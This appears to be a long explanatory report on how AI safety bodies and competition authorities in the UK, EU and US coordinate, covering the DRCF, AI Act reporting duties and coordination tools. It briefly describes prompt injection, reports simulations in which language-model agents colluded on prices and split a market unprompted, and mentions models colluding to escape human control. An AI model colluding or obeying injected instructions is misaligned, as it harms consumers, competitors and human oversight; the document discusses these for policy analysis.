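# How AI safety regulators and competition authorities coordinate

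## AI safety bodies and competition authorities: what each does and where they meet

AI safety bodies are government organisations that test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent severe harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Competition authorities enforce the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers in all industries, including AI. The two now oversee many of the same companies, and an action that serves the purpose of one can defeat the purpose of the other. For example, an agreement between rival developers to delay a dangerous model may make the public safer, but it may also break competition law.

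How safety bodies and competition authorities can coordinate depends first on their legal powers, which are very unequal. In late 2026 the main competition authorities in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States could all compel companies to hand over documents, and could stop unlawful conduct either by their own order or through a court. Among the main safety bodies, only the EU's had comparable powers. The British and American ones could give advice and, with the companies' consent, test models.

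### The safety bodies

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, to examine frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out a regulatory role. The Institute would not determine regulation, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

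The AI Security Institute mainly evaluates AI models, using structured tests of what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. According to the Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, staff have built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks and also run long sessions in which human experts probe for the upper limit of a model's abilities. The Institute passes its findings to policymakers in Britain and abroad, and tells developers about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in the hope that they will fix them.

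The Institute cannot make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public, but they also describe how fragile the arrangement is. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Only legislation could give the Institute a right to access, and the government has moved cautiously. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to explore stronger protections through a cyber security bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents. In the same announcement the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems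 whose risks they could not control, but the Institute had no means of enforcing this.

The EU, by contrast, put its safety body inside a regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act of 2024. These are models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Commission can evaluate these models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions.

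The Act backs requests of this kind with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or require its recall. The Act's original timetable made the fines available from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Safety is only part of the work of the office, which has more than 125 staff in six units. One unit has AI safety in its name, while others promote AI research and adoption.

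In the United States, the safety body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name, which adopts President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It helps companies develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with them, and leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing models before release.

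The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By late 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre's officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and prominence.

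The US government can do more in practice than its lack of legal powers suggests. Its framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and officials had still not released it a month after settling the text in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Yet the White House's request in September was enough to interrupt British access to American models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to require government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. That bill, the MONITOR Act, was one of three pending in Congress in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

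### The competition authorities and their rules

The UK's main competition authority is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In the EU, DG COMP, a department of the European Commission, enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities in the member states. In the United States, where competition law is called antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department divide federal enforcement between them.

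All of them apply versions of the same three rules. The first bars rivals from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or hold back output, and an exchange of commercially sensitive information can count as part of such an agreement. The EU version, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". However, it allows an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The American version, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, lists no such conditions. Courts condemn price-fixing and similar cartels outright and weigh the competitive harms and benefits of most other agreements case by case.

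The second rule prohibits the abuse of market power. A company may lawfully grow to dominate a market, but it may not use that position to shut rivals out, for instance by selling below cost until they fail, tying a second product to one that customers cannot do without, or, in some circumstances, refusing access to something rivals need. US law defines the offence more narrowly, as monopolisation or attempted monopolisation, and US courts have been slower than European ones to make a company deal with its competitors.

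Under the third rule, an authority may oppose a merger or acquisition that would substantially reduce competition. Large deals in the EU and the US must wait for official review before they close. In the UK, companies can choose whether to notify the CMA of most deals, but the CMA can investigate those they do not notify.

The authorities enforce these rules in different ways. The CMA and the European Commission decide cases themselves. They can find that a company has broken the law, order it to stop, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and prohibit a merger, and the company can then appeal. The Justice Department has to persuade a federal court, but it can also prosecute cartels as crimes, and convicted executives can go to prison. The FTC has no criminal powers. It can sue in court, or hold a hearing before its own administrative judge and then issue an order, which the company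 can appeal. The FTC and the CMA also enforce consumer protection law, which they can use against AI companies without showing harm to competition.

Apart from merger review, most of this enforcement comes after a company has acted, and an investigation may take years to reach a decision. Frustration with that pace in digital markets led the EU to adopt the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022, which sets rules of conduct in advance for "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest digital platforms. One of its requirements is interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's. The UK followed with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, under which the CMA designates powerful firms individually and can write conduct requirements for each. The US Congress has passed no equivalent.

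When competition law is enforced after the fact, AI companies that cooperate on safety may not learn whether they acted lawfully until an authority or a private claimant challenges them, so cautious lawyers may advise them not to try. Rules set in advance give more certainty, but the authority must then decide early, with less evidence, which safety reasons will excuse a company from opening its product to rivals.

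### Where the remits meet

An authority's remit is the matters the law allows or requires it to handle. The remits of safety bodies and competition authorities overlap in three areas.

Rivals may want to act together for safety. Two leading developers might, for example, agree to hold back their next models for six months while they test them. The agreement would limit output and technical development, whatever their motive. They would also have a commercial reason to want a mutual pause, because a company that pauses alone can lose its lead. The AI Security Institute found that, in cyber capabilities, recent open models from Chinese developers performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

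Sharing safety information raises a milder form of the same problem. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that competition law could limit what firms tell one another, and suggested that the Institute might act as a trusted intermediary. A developer could then report a dangerous flaw to the Institute, which would tell rivals about the flaw but not about the developer's plans. A government order would avoid the problem more completely. The SAFE AI Act, another of the three US bills, would let the government require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and a company that obeys such an order has made no agreement with anyone. Without such a law, some AI companies have asked for protection from antitrust law, and US officials were resisting the request in December 2026.

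A powerful company may also cite safety as a reason to refuse rivals access. For example, a phone maker with its own AI assistant might bar a competing assistant from reading messages on the phone, arguing that an attacker could trick the assistant into leaking them. The danger may be real, but the refusal may also protect the phone maker's own product. A competition authority may have the power to order access but lack the technical staff to judge the danger. The AI Security Institute, which cannot issue orders, has staff who could test the claim.

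The remaining overlap is in the safety rules themselves, which can burden small firms more than large ones. If the law makes every developer pay for an outside audit before each release, a company of twenty people may face much the same bill as a company of twenty thousand. The AI Act's computing threshold reduces this effect by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest models, but it also means lighter supervision for a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Competition authorities have little to enforce here, because a company doesn't break competition rules by complying with a burdensome safety law. They can advise lawmakers, preferably before the law passes.

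### The tools of coordination

Public authorities in many fields have had to manage overlaps like these, and they use a fairly standard set of tools. From loosest to tightest, these are:

1. A forum, in which authorities meet regularly to compare plans and pool expertise but have no power over one another. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body of four regulators, is an example.
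2. A memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between public bodies on how they will work together, usually not legally binding.
3. Joint guidance, a document in which two authorities explain to companies how to comply with both sets of rules.
4. An information gateway, a legal provision that lets one authority pass confidential information to another.
5. A duty to consult, which obliges an authority to seek another's view before it decides, though not usually to follow it. The AI Act contains a related duty to report matters of interest to competition authorities.
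6. Powers held by two authorities at once, so that either can enforce the same law and they must settle between them who takes each case. The CMA shares its competition powers with several British sector regulators in this way.
7. A single authority, which holds both remits and resolves conflicts internally.

Authorities can usually adopt the first three on their own initiative. The other four generally need legislation, and the weakness of the safety bodies limits how far these can be used. A legislature could require the CMA to consult the AI Security Institute without otherwise changing the Institute, but the two could share enforcement powers only if the Institute became a regulator, which its founders said it was not. The EU is hard to place on this scale because the AI Office and DG COMP are separate departments that apply separate laws, yet both belong to the Commission, which takes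 formal decisions for both.

There are five main views on how to handle the overlap between AI safety regulation and competition law. Some people favour voluntary cooperation between the authorities, on the model of the DRCF. Others want the law to require cooperation, as EU law partly does. A third group would give one authority both jobs. A fourth would give AI companies legal protection when they cooperate on safety, and a fifth would keep competition law in full force.

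## The case for voluntary cooperation: the UK forum of digital regulators

Supporters of voluntary cooperation want competition and safety authorities to stay separate, each with its own legal duties, and to coordinate by agreement. They think a regulator with one clear job develops expertise in it, and Parliament and the courts know whom to hold responsible if the job is done badly. They also think regulators who cooperate by choice can turn to a new technology within months, whereas a legal duty to cooperate stays the same until the legislature finds time to amend it.

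The leading example is the DRCF. Its members are the CMA; Ofcom, the communications regulator; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms. The DRCF argues that its members can take "an agile approach" and respond quickly to changes in technology because the forum has no statutory remit. In March 2022, ministers rejected a House of Lords committee's proposal to give the forum legal power to resolve its members' disputes. They argued that a body able to direct regulators might confuse questions of independence and accountability, according to *DRCF*, an explainer by Rijo (2026) for the trade site PPC Land.

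None of the four members exists to prevent severe harm from AI. Ofcom comes closest, since it enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The DRCF therefore mainly shows how a competition authority can work with regulators of privacy, finance and online content. It would be a model for AI safety only if the same methods also worked for catastrophic risks and with a safety body that has no powers of its own.

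### How the forum works

The CMA, Ofcom and the ICO launched the DRCF on 1 July 2020, the day the CMA published a long study of online platforms and digital advertising. The FCA was an observer at first and became a full member in April 2021. The ICO became a board-led body, the Information Commission, on 30 September 2026, but its functions did not change and the regulators still use the old abbreviation.

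Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the heads of the four regulators meet every quarter and elect one of themselves as chair for a year. Sarah Cardell of the CMA became chair in spring 2025 and still held the post in May 2026. The four also appoint the forum's chief executive, currently Kate Jones, who runs a core team of about 20 people. Most projects use experts who stay in their own organisations. The members split the costs equally unless they all agree otherwise.

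Decisions about the forum's work must be unanimous, and they cannot compel a member to do anything. Each regulator can therefore veto joint work but cannot control how the others use their own powers. If the CMA ordered a platform to share data with competitors, and the ICO thought the order put people's privacy at risk, the forum could bring the two together to discuss it but could not impose a solution if they still disagreed. A regulator can leave the forum by giving notice, which runs for three months or until the end of the current annual workplan, whichever is longer.

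Only independent public bodies with statutory powers over digital services can join the forum, which rules out the AI Security Institute. But members can bring in outside organisations with technical expertise as partners on particular projects.

### The agreements beneath the forum

Much of the cooperation is between pairs of members, under their own agreements. The agreements between the CMA and the ICO are the most important for competition policy.

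In May 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office published a joint statement on competition and data protection. They argued that their agendas were complementary because people who can choose between services can pick one that treats their data better, which gives companies competing for customers more reason to offer such a service. They also recognised that the agendas could clash. An order to share data with rivals may spread personal information more widely, and a large platform may interpret data protection law in ways that suit its business.

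Rijo notes that the statement named two ongoing cases from online advertising. One was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to remove from the Chrome browser the third-party cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Google said the change would improve privacy, but rival advertising companies feared losing data that Google could still collect through its own services. The dispute resembles one in which an AI company cites safety when it closes off a product.

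The CMA and the ICO updated their memorandum of understanding at about the same time, so that they could share information. In such memoranda, British regulators typically agree to consult each other on matters that affect both, and to pass on signs that a company has broken the other's rules. But a memorandum cannot make it lawful to share confidential information. That requires a statutory provision known as an information gateway, and the CMA's and the ICO's gateways are in separate statutes.

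Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 governs what the CMA may disclose. Most of what the CMA learns about a business through its work is confidential, and an official who discloses it unlawfully can go to prison for up to two years. The Act permits disclosure for certain purposes, including helping the CMA carry out its own functions and helping other bodies carry out theirs under statutes that the Act lists. Section 131 of the Data Protection Act 2018 is broader and provides that, with few exceptions, no legal restriction on disclosure stops anyone from giving the ICO information it needs to do its job.

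The ICO is less free to share information with the CMA than the CMA is to share it with the ICO. Under section 132 of the 2018 Act, ICO staff commit an offence if they disclose non-public information about an identifiable person or business without lawful authority. They have that authority if, for example, disclosure is necessary for the ICO's own functions or in the public interest. If the CMA found signs of unlawful data collection while investigating an advertising platform, it could pass them to the ICO with little difficulty, but an ICO official with evidence of a cartel would have to establish that one of the permitted grounds applied before telling the CMA.

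These statutes are written for disclosure to regulators with functions set out in law. The CMA could probably show the AI Security Institute confidential evidence to get technical help with a CMA case. It would have much more trouble sending the Institute evidence to support the Institute's separate safety work, because no statute gives the Institute any functions, and a memorandum would not change that.

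The CMA's dealings with Ofcom and the FCA have a firmer legal basis, because both regulators share its competition powers. Regulations made in 2014 require them to agree with the CMA on who will take each case. If they cannot agree, the CMA decides. Memoranda set out the detailed procedure. Some of the order in the British system therefore comes from legal requirements rather than the voluntary forum.

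The CMA and the ICO have continued to publish together. In August 2023 they issued a paper on website designs that push people into poor choices. In March 2025 they explained how data protection, competition and consumer law affect companies that develop or use open or closed AI models. They also planned to update their 2021 statement during 2024/25 but, according to the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), dropped the plan because the timetable for new data protection legislation had changed. Joint guidance can be quicker to produce than a statute, but regulators have to delay it when the statute it explains is about to change.

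### AI in the workplans and hubs

Each autumn the DRCF asks companies, academics and campaigners what it should work on, and each spring it publishes a workplan. AI was once one project among several and is now part of most of the programme.

The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021) lists "algorithmic processing" as one of four joint projects, alongside the design of online services, advertising technology and encryption. The regulators wanted, where possible, to form single teams, consult outsiders jointly and publish joint findings. They also said, in a passage that supporters of the voluntary model seldom quote, that future challenges might test the limits of what they could do under existing arrangements. They were discussing with the government whether they needed statutory support and new rules on sharing information.

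The forum's 2022/23 plan included work on making algorithms more transparent. In 2024 the forum adopted a three-year vision that combined protecting people online with encouraging innovation and economic growth. By 2025/26 the regulators were planning to share what they knew about auditing AI systems, to study AI agents, and to work out how each other's rules applied to AI so that they could "identify and resolve any points of conflict". Industry supplied just over half of the 47 responses to that year's consultation, and civil society and academia supplied most of the rest.

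The sixth workplan, of 27 April 2026, added research into how consumers see the risks of AI and a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks. It also announced a DRCF Research Lab, which the DRCF (2026) says will coordinate the four regulators' research agendas and support a yearly programme of work across their remits. If it works, the Lab should at least help the regulators avoid paying for duplicate research.

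Companies have had more direct contact with the forum through its advice services. The AI and Digital Hub, a pilot launched in April 2024, answered questions that crossed the remits of two or more members. For example, a start-up building a chatbot that recommends savings accounts from customers' bank records could ask how both financial and data protection rules applied, and get a single free reply. This informal advice could help the company design its product, but it did not count as approval or protect the company from enforcement. After the pilot ended in February 2025, the forum planned to publish its final case studies so other companies could learn from the answers.

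Its successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, opened in October 2025 and works on one technology at a time, beginning with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. The focus has moved from solving one company's problem to gathering evidence from many companies early in a technology's development. Regulators hear about new products sooner this way, but a small firm with an urgent question may have preferred the old service.

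The members also teach one another how to use AI. The DRCF (2026) reported in June on six sessions in which staff compared their methods for writing prompts, testing models and checking for errors. One session covered how AI can detect manipulative website design. The CMA has built an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would, looking for unlawful practices such as "drip pricing", in which compulsory fees appear only late in the checkout. Partly as a result, the CMA opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred more. The CMA developed the tool itself, so the forum can't take credit for these cases, but the sessions gave the other three regulators a chance to learn from it.

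### The paper on AI agents

The DRCF's most substantial work on AI is *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March. Staff reviewed existing research, held workshops with experts from the four regulators and drew on a public call for views from autumn 2025. The workshops used four scenarios from an earlier ICO report, which vary by how capable AI agents become and how widely people adopt them. In "agents in waiting", for instance, the technology is highly capable but few people use it. For each scenario, the experts looked for areas where the regulators' powers might reinforce one another or conflict. This is a reasonable way to find problems early, but it relies on judgement and does not estimate how likely or serious they are. The DRCF adds that the paper is not a statement of policy.

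The regulators' main message on governance is that a company remains responsible for what its AI agents do. They recommend logging which agent took which action and setting clear thresholds at which an agent has to stop and ask a person. They also warn that users who are asked too often start approving requests without reading them. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents interact, because one agent's error can spread through the others before anyone notices. Some respondents wanted regulators to make companies check every component in the chain. Industry respondents said that nobody could monitor every step and asked regulators to concentrate on results.

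One danger to competition that the regulators discuss is that a few large firms could come to dominate, because they already hold the personal data that makes an agent useful and customers may find it hard to switch providers. The regulators see some hope in data portability, which lets customers take their data elsewhere, and in open technical standards that let different companies' agents and tools communicate.

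The other danger is collusion. In several experiments, agents built on large language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to, and in one they divided a market between themselves. As the DRCF points out, all these results come from simulations, so they show that such collusion is possible but not that it happens in real markets. They still raise a problem for competition authorities, because cartel law usually depends on finding some form of agreement or contact between the companies.

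The regulators use a hypothetical large British retailer to show how their duties overlap. The retailer's AI assistant recommends products, deals with complaints, books deliveries and arranges refunds. It can read customers' profiles and purchase histories, and can place orders and apply discounts within set limits. It also connects to outside companies, including couriers, insurers and credit reference agencies, and to other AI agents that adjust prices and manage supplies.

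The ICO would look first at the customer data. If the assistant decides on its own whether to offer someone credit, or in some circumstances a loyalty discount, the decision may have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Data protection law may then require meaningful human involvement. The retailer would also have to tell customers how it uses their data.

The FCA would become involved if the assistant recommended store credit or insurance. The retailer might need FCA authorisation and might have to comply with the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

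Ofcom may have a role if the assistant visits other shops' websites to compare prices or find a substitute for something out of stock, because the assistant could then count in law as a search engine. If it does, the retailer would have to assess and reduce the risk that customers come across illegal content, such as fraud, or content harmful to children.

The CMA could object under consumer law if the assistant obstructed refunds, relied on unfair contract terms or was not open enough about how it worked. It could also act under competition law if the assistant's activities amounted to collusion with other retailers or gave them commercially sensitive information.

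In this example, the retailer has to satisfy four regulators, but none of them forbids what another requires, and a forum is well suited to explaining the combined rules. The duties come closest to conflicting over the search for prices elsewhere. Comparing shops is good for competition, but if it brings the retailer under online safety law, the retailer has a reason to keep customers inside its own catalogue.

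A harder case arises where the paper's support for open standards can conflict with its security advice. The regulators favour open standards because such standards reduce dependence on one provider. In a separate chapter they warn of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will, for example, leak private data. They advise organisations to think carefully about how much access they give an agent. A phone maker could cite that advice to keep a competitor's assistant out of its users' messages, while the competitor could cite the passage on open standards, and the paper gives no way to choose between them.

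The forum planned modest next steps: studying consumer robots, the everyday experience of near-future technology, and how agents might become part of operating systems. Individual regulators take any steps that have legal force. For example, the ICO is writing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and the FCA is letting firms test AI systems under its supervision.

### Consumers and personal agents in 2026

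The project on consumers and AI risk began in June 2026 with the DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026). It has two phases. The questions for July covered which risks people would tolerate in return for convenience or lower prices, how much human oversight they expected, and whom they would hold responsible when something went wrong. The questions for September, addressed to academics and others, covered which tools could keep risks tolerable, including whether regulators outside finance should adopt something like the Consumer Duty.

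Most of the risks on the DRCF's list are familiar consumer problems, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment. But the list also includes AI that gains capabilities or influence faster than people can control it, a central concern of the AI safety bodies. The four regulators rarely touch on that subject, and in the agents paper they had set aside wider societal concerns as outside their remits. Asking consumers about loss of control can reveal how worried they are, but the regulators would need technical evidence to judge whether the worry is justified. The AI Security Institute is the organisation best placed to supply that evidence.

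The forum faced a more immediate test in the autumn, as large technology companies prepared to offer personal AI agents to the British public. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by the four regulators, set out how existing law applied to these products. On 16 November the regulators wrote jointly to ministers about their coordinated work and what they expected of the companies (DRCF, 2026). They complained in the letter that although some firms had approached them early, others had not been consistently early or open with all of them. Loosemore (2026) quotes this complaint with approval in *Latest Agentic Score*.

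Thirteen months passed between the call for views on agents and the letter. The government was already planning a new competition regime for digital markets in March 2021, but the regime did not come into force until January 2025. Supporters of the voluntary model can fairly cite this difference, but it overstates the forum's advantage, because the legislation gave the CMA new powers while the joint statement explained powers the regulators already had.

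Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) said the same day that it had worked closely with the other three regulators in the forum in anticipation of such products, and reminded companies that consumer law applied in full. The FCA had published its own expectations for financial uses of AI agents the day before. The forum had helped the regulators prepare together and give companies a consistent message, but it could not make a company consult them before a launch. If Muse broke the law, one of the four would have to act under its own statute.

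## The case for cooperation required by law: the European Union

Authorities that cooperate by choice can refuse. People who want the law to require cooperation expect refusals when staff are short, an investigation is sensitive, or one authority's findings would embarrass another. They think refusals would do the most damage in these cases, so they want legislation to specify who must inform or consult whom.

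A legal duty also protects the officials who share information. Where unauthorised disclosure can be a crime, as in Britain, officials without a clear rule are safest keeping quiet. The main objection is that an authority can satisfy a duty to report or consult by filing a routine form that changes nothing, and a badly drafted duty may miss important cases.

EU law links AI supervision to competition enforcement in several ways. The most direct link applies to national authorities. It is much less certain that any of the links requires the AI Office to tell DG COMP what it learns about the most capable models.

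### The reporting duty in the AI Act

The AI Act relies heavily on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU law. They have long checked goods such as toys and machinery, and under the Act they also check AI systems. An AI system is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and often runs on a general-purpose model made by another company.

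Article 74(2), whose official text appears in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires market surveillance authorities to report every year to the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities. They must report anything they find during market surveillance that "may be of potential interest" for applying EU competition rules. This threshold is low. If an authority inspecting recruitment software found that the supplier banned customers from using a competing product, it would have to report the ban even if it could not tell whether the ban was lawful.

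But the duty covers only what the authorities come across in their ordinary work. They don't have to look for competition problems, and the competition authorities don't have to reply to the reports or act on them. Under the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, other authorities get information sooner or can ask for it:

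| Who receives information | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission and national competition authorities | Anything of potential interest to competition enforcement | Once a year |
| The European Central Bank | Anything of potential interest to its supervision of banks | Without delay |
| National bodies that protect fundamental rights | Any documentation they request and need for their work | Without undue delay |
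| Market surveillance authorities that cannot get information about a general-purpose model | Whatever the AI Office considers relevant to their investigation | Within 30 days of a request |

Competition authorities can use their own powers to demand documents from companies, but the AI Act gives them no right to ask an AI supervisor for its files. If the supervisor finds an anticompetitive contract in January, the competition authorities may not learn of it until the following winter.

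The reporting duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. By December the authorities had not completed a first annual cycle, so it was too early to judge the results. Outsiders may learn little even after the cycle ends, because Article 74(2) does not require anyone to publish the reports.

The early reports will probably contain little, because in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Inspections should reveal more once the rules apply, because the authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and can see its source code if other checks prove insufficient.

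Two looser provisions could involve competition authorities earlier. A national AI authority that plans to give guidance in an area covered by other EU law must consult the authorities responsible for that law, "as appropriate". If a company tests a new system in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out products under official supervision, the AI authority must involve other authorities whose remits the system falls under. Both provisions are broad enough to include competition, though neither mentions it.

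### The AI Office's place in the Commission

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires the office to work with other "relevant" departments, and singles out the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of Commission scientists who study the algorithms of large platforms. It does not mention DG COMP, the competition department. A competition case about AI would surely make DG COMP relevant, but the decision has no rule on when the AI Office should approach it or what information to provide.

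Another, more demanding article of the decision applies when an AI system falls under a second EU law that the Commission enforces. The AI Office must then ensure that enforcement of that law is "fully coordinated" with enforcement of the AI Act. The decision's examples are the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content. The general competition rules are not among the examples, but the wording allows for other laws.

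The DMA provides the closest working link between the AI Office and DG COMP. The Commission is the DMA's sole enforcer, and staff from DG CONNECT and DG COMP share the work. DG CONNECT, which houses the AI Office, therefore deals with DG COMP regularly, but only about gatekeepers, and a leading AI developer is not necessarily one. When a European Parliament committee discussed a review of the DMA in December 2025, DG COMP official Antoine Babinet said that cloud computing and AI were the big topics in responses to the public consultation, according to a lawyers' commentary on LexBlog.

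The decision also requires the AI Office to set up forums in which AI developers cooperate on good practice and codes of conduct. These must comply with competition rules, but the decision does not assign DG COMP, or anyone else, to check this.

The Commission's internal rules also normally require any department drafting a formal decision to consult others with a legitimate interest before the commissioners adopt it. DG COMP would therefore probably hear about a major AI Act decision affecting the market. But most of what the AI Office learns will never lead to a formal decision.

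### How the 2026 amendments changed the AI Office's role

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Before then, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The amended Act makes the office the only supervisor of such systems and extends its role to systems and models developed within the same corporate group, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

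The EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built on a model from the same provider, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and systems that banks provide. This arrangement took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office therefore oversees an assistant that Google builds on its own Gemini model, while national authorities usually oversee a start-up's assistant that runs on the same model.

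The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises. It can demand information, enter business premises, copy and seal records, question staff, and order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. It can make a company's promises legally binding, fine companies that break the rules, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply. DG COMP has long used similar powers in cartel and monopoly cases. The AI Office is now much more likely to come across the contracts and internal emails that competition investigators look for.

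The lawmakers added several duties to share information, but none mentions competition, and they left the competition reporting duty in Article 74(2) unchanged. The new duties include two for the AI Office. It must warn the national market surveillance authority before it bans an AI system in that country, and it must answer within four months when national authorities ask it to act. The amendments also require market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights bodies to exchange information where necessary.

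It is unclear whether the AI Office must report under Article 74(2). That article places the duty on market surveillance authorities, and the Act's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, describes such an authority as "the national authority" that carries out market surveillance. The AI Office is not a national authority, so on a narrow reading, the amendments moved the biggest AI developers' own products from authorities that must report to one that does not have to.

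There is a good argument for reading the reporting duty broadly enough to cover the AI Office. In the introductory part of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council write that the AI Office has "the same role and responsibility" as a market surveillance authority when it supervises AI systems, which would include the responsibility to report. But the binding articles give the AI Office the *powers* of a market surveillance authority without mentioning its duties, and an introductory passage cannot create a duty by itself. The broader reading still makes more sense, because nothing suggests that lawmakers meant to narrow the reporting duty when they changed supervisors, but neither the Commission nor a court has to adopt it.

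Even on the broader reading, Article 74(2) covers only AI systems. The AI Office tests general-purpose models for severe risks under a separate section of the Act, and those tests probably do not count as market surveillance. So the AI Office may have to report an anticompetitive contract it finds while investigating a chatbot, but probably not one it finds while testing the model behind the chatbot.

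DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) raises the possibility that a large-scale competition breach involving a very capable model could count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The law firm notes that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the EU market, and that the Commission's code of practice for model developers mentions models colluding with one another. If this is right, developers might have to report serious competition breaches to the AI Office.

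DLA Piper accepts that the point is unsettled, and the argument looks weak. The Act defines a serious incident mainly as harm to people, critical infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and a cartel does not fit easily into any of these. The code lists collusion among the tendencies that could make a model unsafe, such as working with other AI systems to escape human control, and this use of the term has little to do with prices.

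### The DMA high-level group and its paper on AI

Article 40 of the DMA created a high-level group of regulators to advise the Commission on applying the DMA consistently with other laws. The Commission chairs the group. According to LexBlog, its members represent the European networks of authorities for competition, consumer protection, electronic communications and audiovisual media, and the EU's two data protection bodies. Like the UK's DRCF, the group cannot order its members to do anything. The main legal difference is that the DMA requires the group to exist, whereas the DRCF depends on its members' continued agreement.

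Lawmakers designed the group in 2022, two years before they adopted the AI Act, and no network of AI supervisors has a seat. AI Office staff could attend for the Commission, but national AI authorities are represented only where they overlap with regulators that already have seats.

The DMA High-Level Group has a sub-group on AI. At the sub-group's second meeting, on 10 April 2025, the Commission presented a discussion paper on competition problems in AI and asked members to add their observations. This led to the *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, which the full group endorsed on 12 December 2025, according to LexBlog. The Commission's registration stamp is dated 17 December.

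The regulators identify two main threats to competition. One is control over the route to customers. AI services depend on cloud computing, which a few companies dominate. A gatekeeper that builds its own assistant into a popular product can also make rivals' assistants harder to find or use. The other threat is control over data. The regulators think records of how people use AI services are especially valuable, because a company with more users collects more data, which helps it improve its product and attract still more users.

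The regulators find that the same AI feature may fall under both the DMA and general competition law, and that several laws regulate manipulative design and the portability of users' data. They see some tension between the DMA, which can require companies to share data, and data protection law, which requires companies to process as little personal data as possible. The regulators want the authorities to agree on definitions of AI services and to interpret the laws consistently.

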